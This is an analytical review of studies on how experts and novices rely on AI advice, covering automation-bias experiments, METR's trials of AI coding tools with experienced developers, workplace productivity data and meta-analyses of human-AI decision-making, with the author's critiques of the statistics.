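A professional may discount an algorithm because they know the work or because they know what algorithms get wrong. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, measured both kinds of knowledge in about 9,000 adults from nine countries. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they identified ten aircraft under time pressure. In most rounds, they then received an identification from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer.

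The researchers built an index of AI background from a short quiz about AI, experience of programming and AI applications, and exposure to AI in the news or conversation. After adjustment for other characteristics, people with the lowest scores changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. This rose to 25% in the middle of the range and fell to 16% at the top. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and that people learn its limits as they learn more about it. Few participants were at the top of the range, as only 25 answered both quiz questions correctly.

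Skill at the task had a separate effect. For each practice aircraft people had identified correctly, they changed their answer after AI advice about one percentage point less often. So knowledge of the job and extensive knowledge of AI can both reduce reliance, and researchers who record only job titles cannot tell which is responsible.

Changing an answer less often is not necessarily better. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was correct, so it was right only about half the time. In the simple model of advice-taking, following such advice indiscriminately lowers the accuracy of anyone who does better than chance. Participants had no way of knowing that the advice was so unreliable, and some heard that the AI had "undergone extensive testing and training".

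#### West Point cadets

Horowitz and Kahn defended using members of the public as participants partly by arguing that there was no reason to expect the people who would do this job to perform differently. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university.

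The cadets were right in 77% of practice rounds, compared with 52% for the public, who were barely better than chance. The cadets also followed wrong AI advice less often. The published rates are 3.9% for the cadets and 9.0% for the public, but these appear to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those with correct advice. Adjusted to count only rounds with wrong advice, the rates are 8.3% and 18.2%.

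Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice at similar rates, in 44.4% and 45.1% of rounds. These figures are hard to accept because only about half of the advice was correct, so they would mean that people rejected roughly nine in ten correct recommendations. The counts probably include many rounds in which a participant already had the right answer and so had no reason to change it. They therefore cannot show whether avoiding bad advice also led the cadets to miss good advice.

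The cadets knew more about AI than the public did. But once the researchers had accounted for which group a person belonged to, neither AI background nor practice accuracy predicted who followed wrong advice, although five practice rounds are too few to measure a person's skill well. The remaining difference between the groups could come from military training, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, or from other differences between the samples. The cadets took the test in 2025 and the public in 2022, before ChatGPT became widely used. The public sample also came from nine countries and was 57% female, while the cadet sample was 28% female.

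Like the French aircrew, the cadets paid attention to stated reliability. They changed 8.5% of their answers when the source was well tested and 4.6% when it was still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. But cadets are still students, so the experiment does not show how an officer with 15 years' service would respond.

### When discounting advice is a mistake

Logg and colleagues treat professionals' reluctance to change their answers as an error that makes them less accurate, while Kahn and colleagues treat a similar reluctance among cadets as a sign of better judgement. Both interpretations are reasonable, because the right weight to give advice depends on how accurate the person and the advice are.

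Let P be the typical error of a person's first estimate and A the typical error of the advice (strictly, their standard deviations). If neither is systematically too high or too low, and their errors are independent, the weight that gives the most accurate final estimate is

best weight = P² / (P² + A²).

The table applies this to advice with a typical error of 10 percentage points.

| Person's typical error alone | Best weight on advice | Error at the best weight | Error at a weight of 0.1 |
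|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 0.8 | 8.9 | 18.0 |
| 10 points | 0.5 | 7.1 | 9.1 |
| 5 points | 0.2 | 4.5 | 4.6 |

Nearly ignoring advice barely reduces accuracy for someone whose own error is half that of the advice, but it leaves someone whose error is twice that of the advice with about double the error they could have had. Researchers therefore need to know how accurate a person was alone before they can treat a weight of 0.1 as evidence of arrogance or good judgement.

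Experts have more reason to discount an algorithm's advice if they tend to go wrong on the same questions as the algorithm. For the expert in the last row, a correlation of 0.5 between the two sets of errors reduces the best weight on the advice to zero. An expert may also have information about a particular case that the algorithm lacks, as the court officials and child-protection staff sometimes did.

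The case for calling it an error is that professionals can seldom be sure they have this advantage, as the comparisons of clinicians with simple formulas suggest. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

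People can also discount advice reasonably and still turn out to be wrong. Logg and colleagues' participants learned almost nothing about how the algorithm worked or how accurate it had been, so a professional with a good forecasting record would have had more reason to be cautious about its advice than one without. To find out which professionals were right to discount the advice, researchers would need to score both their first forecasts and the advice on many more than three events, and tell them the algorithm's past accuracy before they decide.

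## Experienced programmers and analysts working with AI tools

The forecasters and military aircrew received advice on one question at a time. Software developers now use AI tools that write the code, while the developer decides what to ask for, keep and correct. Researchers therefore usually measure how long the work takes, or how much gets done, instead of how often people follow advice. These tools also improve within months, so a sound result about professionals can soon become outdated. That happened to a trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

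### Sixteen developers on their own projects

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 open-source developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects were large, averaging 1.1 million lines of code, and had strict standards for new contributions.

Each developer listed real tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether the developer could use AI on that task. If so, the developer could choose any AI tool, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models available in early 2025. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

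The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. Tasks took 19% longer when the developer could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), although almost everyone had expected AI to shorten them. The table shows the forecasts and the result in minutes, for a task that would take 100 minutes without AI.

| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 61 |
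| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | 62 |
| Developers' forecast before the work | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

### Feeling faster and being faster

After weeks of working with AI, the developers still believed it had saved them time. This belief may have prolonged the slowdown, because developers who noticed it could have stopped using the tool. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and in screen recordings they spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. Some said working with AI took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study, so they may have valued ease as well as speed. In *Does AI really make coding faster?*, Nate Rush, one of the researchers, told Davison that the study measures only time savings and does not fully explain the gap in perception.

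The developers could tell roughly which tasks suited AI, but they were wrong about its average effect. AI did not slow them down on tasks where they expected it to save at least a third of the time, and it slowed them down most where they expected it to save the least.

Later claims about speed are hard to interpret for the same reason. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median reported gain in the value of their work was smaller, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording. Speed and value need not rise together, since a person can be much faster at building a chart that hardly matters. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR could inspect public work by two of the seven people who claimed the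 most extreme gains, and judged that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so respondents may have been unusually keen users of AI.

### What randomising tasks can establish

Sixteen people would usually be too few for a trial that gave half of them AI and compared the two halves, because one unusually fast developer could distort the result. In METR's trial each developer worked both with and without AI, so a fast developer lowered both averages. The researchers also adjusted for the difficulty of each task:

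log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast time without AI) + error,

where AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 if not. The percentage change in time is e^β − 1, so the 19% slowdown corresponds to a β of about 0.17.

The developers made their forecasts before the coin flip, so adjusting for them cannot bias the comparison. The adjustment makes the estimate more precise because forecast and actual times had a correlation of about 0.6. It removes roughly 36% of the variation in times, which improves precision about as much as having 56% more tasks would. It also corrects for chance differences between the tasks with and without AI. The raw averages differed by 34%, partly because the tasks with AI happened to be somewhat longer to begin with.

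The trial is much less informative about other developers because it included only 16, just as five radiologists reading thousands of scans reveal little about radiologists in general. The published interval implies a standard error of about 0.079 for β, mainly from variation between tasks. If the true β also varied between developers with a standard deviation of 0.2 (an invented figure), and these 16 were a random sample, the interval for developers in general would run from about 1% faster to 43% slower. When Becker and colleagues allowed for the choice of developers by resampling them, their interval also widened somewhat.

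The 16 developers were not a random sample either. The researchers selected about 20 people with long experience of their projects from the 51 who filled in an interest form, and several of them dropped out. Developers who depended heavily on AI had a reason not to take part, because they would have to work without it on about half their tasks.

A trial this small provides little evidence about subgroups. The only developer who initially reported more than 50 hours of Cursor use appeared to be faster with AI, which suggested that practice might eliminate the slowdown. After publication, a second developer reported a mistake on the form and said they had used Cursor for over 100 hours before the study. AI had slowed that developer down, and including both changed the estimate for experienced Cursor users from a speed-up of about 25% to roughly zero.

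### Why earlier experiments found speed-ups

Earlier experiments had mostly found that AI made programmers faster. Becker and colleagues describe one by Peng and colleagues in which developers wrote a very basic web server. Peng's experiment differed from METR's trial in almost every respect.

| | Web-server experiment | METR's trial |
|---|---|---|
| Task | A small new program, the same for everyone | Bugs and features from the developer's own list |
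| Familiarity with the code | No existing project to know | Five years on the project, on average |
| Standard to meet | Automatic tests that participants could see | The project's own standards, usually with review by another developer |
| AI | A model less capable than GPT-4 | Mainly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet |
| Result | 56% faster | 19% slower |

METR's developers had the better tools and still did worse with them, so weaker AI cannot explain the difference. Their familiarity with the code is a more plausible reason. They knew where a change belonged and which odd-looking line had to stay because older data depended on it, and the AI did not. AI also slowed them more on the kinds of task they knew best, although Becker and colleagues warn that the trial was too small to test such differences properly. Writing a web server is also a common exercise, so the AI had probably seen many similar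 programs in training.

The two experiments differed in too many ways to separate these explanations. An expert might gain a lot from AI in an unfamiliar project, and a student might lose time in a project with a million lines of code. Becker and colleagues said that their results did not apply to most developers or to future AI.

### The follow-up and the developers who refused

METR began a second trial in August 2025, a month after publishing the first. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had also taken part in the first trial.

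| | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Neither of the later estimates establishes a speed-up, but the change since the first trial is better supported. If the estimates in the first two rows are treated as independent, the difference between them has a p-value of about 0.02. This is only a rough test, because the ten who returned may have differed from the other six all along. A fairer test would compare the same ten people's results in both trials.

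The new developers came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. If working on large, mature projects caused the original slowdown, the new developers should have gained more than the returning ones, but their estimated gain was smaller. The difference could easily be due to chance, so it neither supports nor refutes that explanation.

Becker and colleagues consider all these later estimates unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks to avoid having to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably led more developers to refuse.

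#### How refusal biases the result

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes without AI. With AI, five would take 40 minutes and five would take 110, so the average would be 75 minutes, a saving of 25%. If the developer withholds from the study four of the five tasks on which AI helps, the average with AI for the remaining six is about 98 minutes, a saving of about 2%. The coin flips still assign those six tasks fairly, but the study now estimates AI's effect only on tasks the developer was willing to risk doing by hand.

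Refusing to take part has a similar effect on the average across developers. If half of all developers save 40% of their time with AI and the other half save nothing, the true average saving is 20%. If a third of the first group and all of the second join the trial, the measured average will be 10%.

Some developers also failed to finish tasks after learning that they could not use AI, and one finished none of them. This is more serious because it makes the two sets of completed tasks different. If half the tasks take 60 minutes without AI and half take 180, and AI saves a quarter of the time on both, the averages should be 120 minutes without AI and 90 with it. If developers abandon half of the long tasks assigned without AI, the average without AI falls to 100 minutes and the saving appears to be 10% instead of 25%. Adjusting for forecast length would correct the error in this example,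 but not the error from abandoning tasks that turned out to be unexpectedly slow without AI, which are probably the ones people are most tempted to abandon.

If developers avoid the tasks and trials in which AI would help most, all three kinds of refusal make it look less useful than it is. Developers' forecasts in the first trial ranked the tasks roughly correctly, which is some reason to think they can tell where AI will help. Becker and colleagues therefore think the true speed-up is likely larger than their estimates, but they call the data very weak evidence of how much larger. An online analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimates a speed-up of about 20% under deliberately generous assumptions about the missing tasks and developers, though its author does not present this as a best guess.

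Some developers also found it hard to say how long any one task had taken, which would have been a problem even if everyone had taken part. They now ran several AI agents (programs that carry out a job in many steps with little supervision) at once, and worked on something else while an agent was busy.

### Pull requests at one company

Studies that use records of ordinary work don't need to forbid participants from using AI. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling output, measured by merged pull requests per engineer, within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, and merging it makes the change part of the product.

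The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI accounted for only part of that increase. He and colleagues compared how developers' output changed after they started using AI with how it changed over the same months for coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their preferred estimate is that AI raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level. About 12% came as soon as a developer began using AI, and most of the rest came as they used it more.

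The size of this effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Productive developers also produce more AI-written code, which makes heavy use look more beneficial than it is. Two alternative methods, which compare new users only with people who had not yet started, give average adoption effects of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a benefit that grows over time. They also regard the company as an unusually favourable case because it did not limit spending on AI tools.

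Output rose by 27% among the most junior engineers, 42% among senior engineers and 39% among the next grade up, but the differences between engineering grades were not significant. The age of the code mattered more than seniority, with output rising by 44% in projects started since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, where the rise was not significant. This is consistent with the slowdown in METR's first trial, which covered only large, mature projects, although the newer projects at this company also used more modern programming languages and tools.

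#### Why output and time can disagree

A developer's output depends on more than speed:

pull requests per month = (hours worked ÷ hours per task) × pull requests per task.

If nothing else changed, METR's 19% slowdown would reduce output by 16%, and a 46% rise in output would mean each task took about 32% less time. But output also rises if people work longer, split one change into several, choose small jobs that suit AI, or let agents work in parallel. METR's first trial excluded most of these possibilities by fixing the list of tasks before randomly assigning each one. This also excluded a real benefit of AI, which can make it worthwhile to do tasks a developer would otherwise have skipped.

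He and colleagues checked whether the gain came from developers splitting their work into smaller pull requests or working more days. The typical pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers do not seem to have split up their work. Extra working days accounted for at most a fifth of the gain. The researchers could not measure the value of the added code.

Some of the extra work fell on reviewers, who each had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68% as the company turned to automated review. Developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, but code could have become harder to maintain without being reversed. METR did not count reviewers' time either, only the hours of the developer doing the task.

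AI tools may raise the number of finished products much less than the number of pull requests. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* reports on research by MIT and the Wharton School covering more than 100,000 developers. Lines of code rose by 741%, pull requests by 65% and software releases by 20% when developers used agents that wrote code alongside them. All three figures could be correct, but each alone would give a very different impression of AI's effect.

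### Twenty professionals and a flawed analysis

Neither METR nor He and colleagues tested whether people understood the work they had produced with AI. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, October 2026) describes a study in which 20 employees of a large technology company thought aloud while using an AI agent. Five were data scientists, and the rest were designers, product managers and software engineers. All had 30 minutes to do the same task with the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

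Participants had to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The data did not record who had left, and the instructions said so. Participants therefore had to invent a stand-in for leaving, and the agent's usual solution was circular. For example, it might label people who work long hours as likely to leave and then use their hours to predict that label. Such a model appears more than 90% accurate but has learned nothing about who leaves.

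Ma and colleagues classed eight participants as experts and 12 as novices, based on the participants' ratings of their own experience and confidence in data science. The experts had not demonstrated superior performance, and the novices were all professionals in their own jobs.

| | Self-rated experts | Self-rated novices |
|---|---|---|
| Produced a working analysis with example results | 2 of 8 | 6 of 12 |
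| Average score for validity | 59% | 50% |
| Average score for understanding their own analysis | 51% | 22% |
| Built a model with the circular flaw | 4 of 6 who built one | 7 of 9 who built one |

Expertise seems to have affected understanding most. The experts more often broke the problem into steps, explored the data and challenged the agent's choices, while the novices more often pasted in the instructions and accepted the result. But three of the eight experts scored zero for understanding. One of them handed the work to several agents at once and ran out of time before reading their output. Even the difference in understanding needs confirmation (p is about 0.12 in a simple test on the published averages). The difference in finished analyses could easily be chance (p = 0.37), and experts were not clearly better at avoiding the circular flaw.

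The way people worked predicted the outcome better than their expertise did. Those who kept more control of the work understood it better (a correlation of 0.73) but completed less of it (−0.59). One designer sent the agent two prompts, got full marks for completeness and could explain nothing about the model. The time limit probably exaggerated this trade-off. The company had used the same task in hiring and given applicants several days, which would give an expert time to both check and finish the analysis.

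Participants' self-assessments were again unreliable. Seven of the 12 novices stayed less involved than they had said they would, and none stayed more involved. Participants who trusted AI more were also more confident in their results, but their analyses were no better.

### Separating the people from the tools

METR's figure of 19% applies to experienced developers working on familiar projects with the AI of early 2025, and is not a lasting property of experts. The low share of AI suggestions that the developers accepted is also likely to change as AI improves. Their difficulty in judging how much time AI saved them more plausibly has to do with people than with the tools. The survey gives some reason to suspect that this difficulty persists, but nobody has measured the gap between estimated and actual time saved with 2026 tools. The effect of familiarity depends on both the developer and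 the AI, because knowing a project well is an advantage over AI only while the AI lacks that knowledge.

Repeating the trial with new tools cannot separate these influences, because the developers change as well. They learn to use AI, take on different work and may lose some skill at working without it. The study by He and colleagues had the same problem, because better models arrived while developers were gaining experience. As a check, the researchers tested a made-up release date, which appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones.

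A repeated study could separate the effect of a better tool from the effect of changes in the developers or their work by keeping the old tool as one of its conditions. Suppose that in 2025 a task took 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it. In a later trial, the same developers do similar tasks in 100 minutes without AI, 105 with the 2025 tool and 80 with a new one (invented figures). The fall from 105 to 80 is due to the tool, because the people and the date are the same. The fall from 119 to 105 is due to changes in the developers or their work. Researchers would need continued access to the old model, which its maker may withdraw.

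METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that compared two AI models. Participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI run faster, and METR randomly assigned them either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody had to work without AI, so people had less reason to refuse to take part. But the pilot cannot show how much either model helps compared with no AI, and because METR chose the task, participants could not draw on years of familiarity with their own code.

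Measuring the total benefit of AI tools still requires some professionals to do some work without them. Becker and colleagues suggest shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay. Researchers could also forbid AI on a fifth of the tasks instead of half, which might persuade more people to join and to submit the tasks they care about. But this design would need about 56% more tasks for an equally precise estimate.

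## What comparisons across many studies show

Pilots, radiologists, judges and programmers do different work with different tools, so results from one profession cannot show whether professionals in general respond to advice differently from novices. To find general patterns, some researchers have combined the results of many studies, and a few have tested two groups of people within one project. However, the task and the AI usually change along with the participants.

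### Who takes part

Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, surveyed experiments on AI-assisted decisions. They called for common frameworks for designing studies, so that researchers could build on each other's work and produce knowledge that generalises. Later reviews suggest that most researchers still test novices.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) examined 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance on AI advice, 20 of which used lay people or online workers. The studies had 309 participants on average, far more than most studies of professionals, but in 45% of them the task did not match the participants' expertise. Seven studies simulated the AI. About half of the 22 studies listed the choice of lay participants or unsuitable tasks as a limitation.

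Research on explainable AI, which gives reasons for its output, has a similar gap. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, found that only 12 of 41 papers tested the domain experts the system was intended for. Those totals appear to include repeats, because the survey lists a paper once for each task it studied. Without the repeats, the count is about 11 of 37, so the share is about 30% either way.

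Both reviews found that researchers usually measure expertise by asking participants to rate their own. Ziadeh and Knoche recommend reporting knowledge of the subject, of data analysis and of AI separately, along with more objective evidence such as education, years of experience and certificates. That would help readers compare studies, although such credentials are better evidence that someone is a professional than that they are an expert.

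### Two ways to count over-reliance

Studies also measure reliance in different ways, which can make experts and novices look different even if they treat advice identically. Ten of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review used what they call the traditional view, in which a person over-relies whenever the AI and the person's final answer are both wrong. Another ten used a newer approach that also considers the person's first answer. It measures how often people who were initially wrong switched to correct advice (s1 in the simple model of advice-taking) and how often people who were initially right resisted wrong advice (1 − s0).

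The table applies both measures to the model's novice and expert when the aid is wrong. The novice and expert each abandon a correct first answer 20% of the time, and their errors are independent of the aid's.

| When the aid is wrong | Novice, right in 60% of cases alone | Expert, right in 90% of cases alone |
|---|---|---|
| Already had the wrong answer | 40% | 10% |
| Switched from right to wrong | 12% | 18% |
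| Over-reliance, traditional view | 52% | 28% |
| Switches as a share of correct first answers | 20% | 20% |

By the traditional measure, the novice over-relies nearly twice as often as the expert. But most of the novice's errors are unrelated to the advice, and the aid misleads the expert more often because the expert would have answered more cases correctly without it. A reviewer who compared traditional figures from a study of novices and a study of experts could therefore mistake a difference in skill for a difference in reliance.

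### What 106 experiments found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They included only experiments that reported the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

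The experiments used different scales, so the researchers converted each result to Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation among participants. A g of 0.5 means the averages are half a standard deviation apart.

| Comparison | Average g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| People with AI against whichever was better alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
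| The same, where people were better than the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI usually helped people, but on average people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that studies in which AI helped people were more likely to be published, so the first result may be somewhat too favourable. They found no such signs for the second result.

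The last two rows matter most for the choice of participants. When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination tended to beat both. When the AI was more accurate, the combination tended to do worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, who drew participants from the same pool for several tasks and used an AI with 73% accuracy in each. People judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's own accuracy. People classifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI.

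The online participants thus behaved like novices on one task and more like experts on the other. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI overall are also better at deciding when to trust it. But the tasks may also have differed in how easily people could recognise the AI's mistakes, so this explanation is still a hypothesis.

#### Whether the type of participant mattered

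Vaccaro and colleagues also tested whether results depended on the type of participant. They found no significant difference, either in how much AI improved people's performance or in whether people and AI together outperformed the better of the two working alone. Whether the AI explained its advice or displayed its confidence also made no significant difference. They conclude that these factors do not affect how well people and AI work together on average, and suggest that researchers pay them less attention.

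That conclusion is too strong for participant type, because the experiments varied enormously. In comparisons with the better of the human or the AI alone, about 98% of the variation in results came from something other than sampling error. The researchers also tested each factor separately, so their test of participant type did not control for the task, the AI's accuracy or whether the participants were better than the AI.

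An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose experts and novices get the same average results when they are in the same position relative to the AI, but experts are better than the AI in 60% of their experiments and novices in only 20% of theirs. With the averages in the table, experts would have a mean g of 0.6 × 0.46 + 0.4 × (−0.54) = 0.06, and novices would have 0.2 × 0.46 + 0.8 × (−0.54) = −0.34. The gap of 0.40 would come entirely from how often each group is better than the AI. If experts instead did worse by 0.40 than novices in the same position, the two differences would cancel out and the analysis would find no effect of participant type.

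Adjusting for relative accuracy would only partly solve the problem. The adjustment is appropriate if a radiologist outperforms an AI because the researcher chose a weak one. But the radiologist may outperform it because of expertise, and then the adjustment would remove part of the effect the researcher wants to study. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to give both groups the same cases and the same AI.

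### When reviewers count studies

Ziadeh and Knoche tried to explain why only some studies find automation bias. The four studies that found no bias all tested professionals on tasks that fitted their work. Five that did find it recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Three studies of professionals doing realistic work found weaker evidence of bias. They propose that people with nothing to gain from checking an AI's advice save effort by accepting it.

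Motivation may well contribute, but this pattern is weak evidence for it. In the studies that found bias, participants often had to predict the future, which Ziadeh and Knoche themselves consider a possible cause of automation bias. Studies of professionals also tend to be small, which makes them more likely to miss a real bias. The survey's counts are inconsistent too, since it reports nine studies with evidence of bias but divides them into groups of five, two and three, which total ten. And professionals with strong reasons to check can still follow bad advice, as the airline pilots did when they shut down a healthy engine.

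### Clinicians and lay people in one project

Comparing two populations within one project should be fairer, but only if both do the same task. Mosier and Skitka's group gave pilots and students different tasks. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) has the same limitation. It tested 12 clinicians with expertise in dermatology and 104 lay people, most of them university staff or students.

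The clinicians diagnosed ten skin images, and the lay participants played blackjack. Both groups used a concept model, an AI that first identifies features a person can understand, such as scaling or a raised patch in a skin image, and then bases its recommendation on them. All the clinicians and half of the lay participants could change a feature if they thought the AI had got it wrong, or to see how the recommendation would change.

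| | Clinicians | Lay participants |
|---|---|---|
| AI's accuracy | 70% on the ten images | About 99% or 81%, depending on the version |
| Agreed with the AI when they left the features alone | 81.8% | 77.1% |
| Agreed with the AI when they changed features | 78.1% | 86.7% |

Changing features was associated with slightly less agreement with the AI among clinicians and more among lay people. Furby and colleagues conclude that it helped clinicians avoid trusting the AI too much, but may have led lay participants to over-trust it.

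Their measure of agreement makes this hard to establish. It counts a match with any of the AI's recommendations, so people who changed features had more chances to agree. When only the first recommendation counts, lay participants who changed features agreed with the AI 76.7% of the time, almost the same as the 77.1% for those who did not.

Clinicians agreed with the first recommendation in 65.6% of the cases in which they changed features and in 81.8% of the other cases. The published p-value of 0.03 appears to come from this comparison. But the AI made its first recommendation before the clinicians changed anything, so the changes cannot have affected it. A simpler explanation is that clinicians examined the features more closely when they already doubted the AI.

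The two groups may still have used the controls differently. After all the changes, clinicians agreed with the AI's last recommendation 65.6% of the time, and lay participants 83.3%. This gap could reflect expertise, but it could also reflect the tasks, since a blackjack player can check the AI's features by adding up the cards, while a clinician has to judge whether a patch of skin is scaly. The clinicians' figures also come from only seven clinicians, who made changes in 32 cases. Neither group became significantly more accurate by changing features.

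### Factory workers, radiologists and online participants

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) came closer to isolating expertise. In the first experiment, 48 workers at a Siemens factory looked for defects in 200 images of circuit boards. All of them saw an AI's score for each image, and half, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap of the areas the AI flagged as suspicious. In a similar second experiment, 113 US radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays.

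They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the percentage of normal images and the percentage of abnormal images that a person classifies correctly.

| | Factory workers, score only | Factory workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Followed the AI when it was right | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
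| Overruled the AI when it was wrong | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Heatmaps improved balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points for the factory workers and 4.7 points for the radiologists, both significant improvements. All participants had the AI's score, so the experiments measure the benefit of adding the heatmap and cannot show whether people did better with AI than without it.

Senoner and colleagues expected experts to compare the heatmap with their own knowledge, and so to follow good advice and reject bad advice more often. The factory workers did both. The radiologists followed good advice more often but, if anything, rejected bad advice less often. The heatmap seems to have made the AI more persuasive to them whether or not it was right. They still became more accurate, because the AI was right in most cases. Average accuracy can therefore improve in two professions even when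 the effects on how people rely on the AI differ.

The researchers then repeated the factory task with people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. These participants gained 6.3 points from the heatmap, compared with the factory workers' 7.7. Based on the published standard errors, the 95% interval for the difference between the two gains is about −4 to 7 points (p is about 0.6). On defect detection, the online participants gained 11.3 points and the factory workers 11.0. A researcher who had tested only online participants would have correctly concluded that the heatmap helped factory workers, and would have had a good estimate of how much.

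This is some of the best evidence that a result can carry over from novices to professionals, but the task may have made that unusually easy. The factory workers saw a picture of a faultless product beside each image. Once a heatmap marks the right place, someone who knows nothing about electronics can see that a component is missing by comparing the two. There is no equivalent picture for a patient's lungs, and Senoner and colleagues did not repeat the X-ray task with lay people.

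The two professional groups' gains differed by 3.0 points, about twice the difference between factory workers and online participants. Neither difference is significant, but results from one profession still may not apply to another.

Hedges' g, which divides a gain by the standard deviation of scores, would make the gap between the professions look larger. If the groups with and without heatmaps were about equal in size, the published standard errors imply a standard deviation of about 7.5 points among factory workers and 9.6 among radiologists. The factory workers' 7.7-point gain is then a g of about 1.0, and the radiologists' 4.7-point gain is a g of about 0.5. The factory workers gained 1.6 times as much as the radiologists in percentage points but about twice as much in g. A meta-analysis can therefore find a difference between experts and novices partly because scores vary less within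 one group.

### Changing the task and keeping the people

Changing the task may alter a study's result even when the participants are alike. If so, a difference between a study of professionals and a study of novices may have little to do with expertise. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested the effect of changing the task, using pictures of meals. A simulated AI judged whether the fat content of each meal was above a certain percentage. It explained its answer with either four pictures of similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

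In the proxy task, people used the explanation to predict what the AI would decide. Researchers often use such tasks to test whether an explanation is easy to understand. In the "actual task", 102 online participants decided about the fat content themselves. Most saw the AI's recommendation with both types of explanation, and the rest saw either the recommendation alone or no AI output.

| | Proxy task | Actual task |
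|---|---|---|
| Preferred the AI that showed similar meals | 62% | 37% |
| Preferred the AI that listed ingredients | 38% | 63% |
| Accuracy with similar meals, when the AI was wrong | 40% | 63% |
| Accuracy with ingredients, when the AI was wrong | 41% | 48% |

People preferred different explanations depending on the task. Pictures of similar meals also helped people catch the AI's mistakes when they made their own decisions, but the proxy task did not show this benefit. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results. They suggest that people have to study the explanation to complete the proxy task, but can ignore it when they only have to decide about the meal.

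Even in the actual task, asking participants what they preferred would have been misleading. They liked and trusted the list of ingredients more, although it left them more vulnerable to wrong advice.

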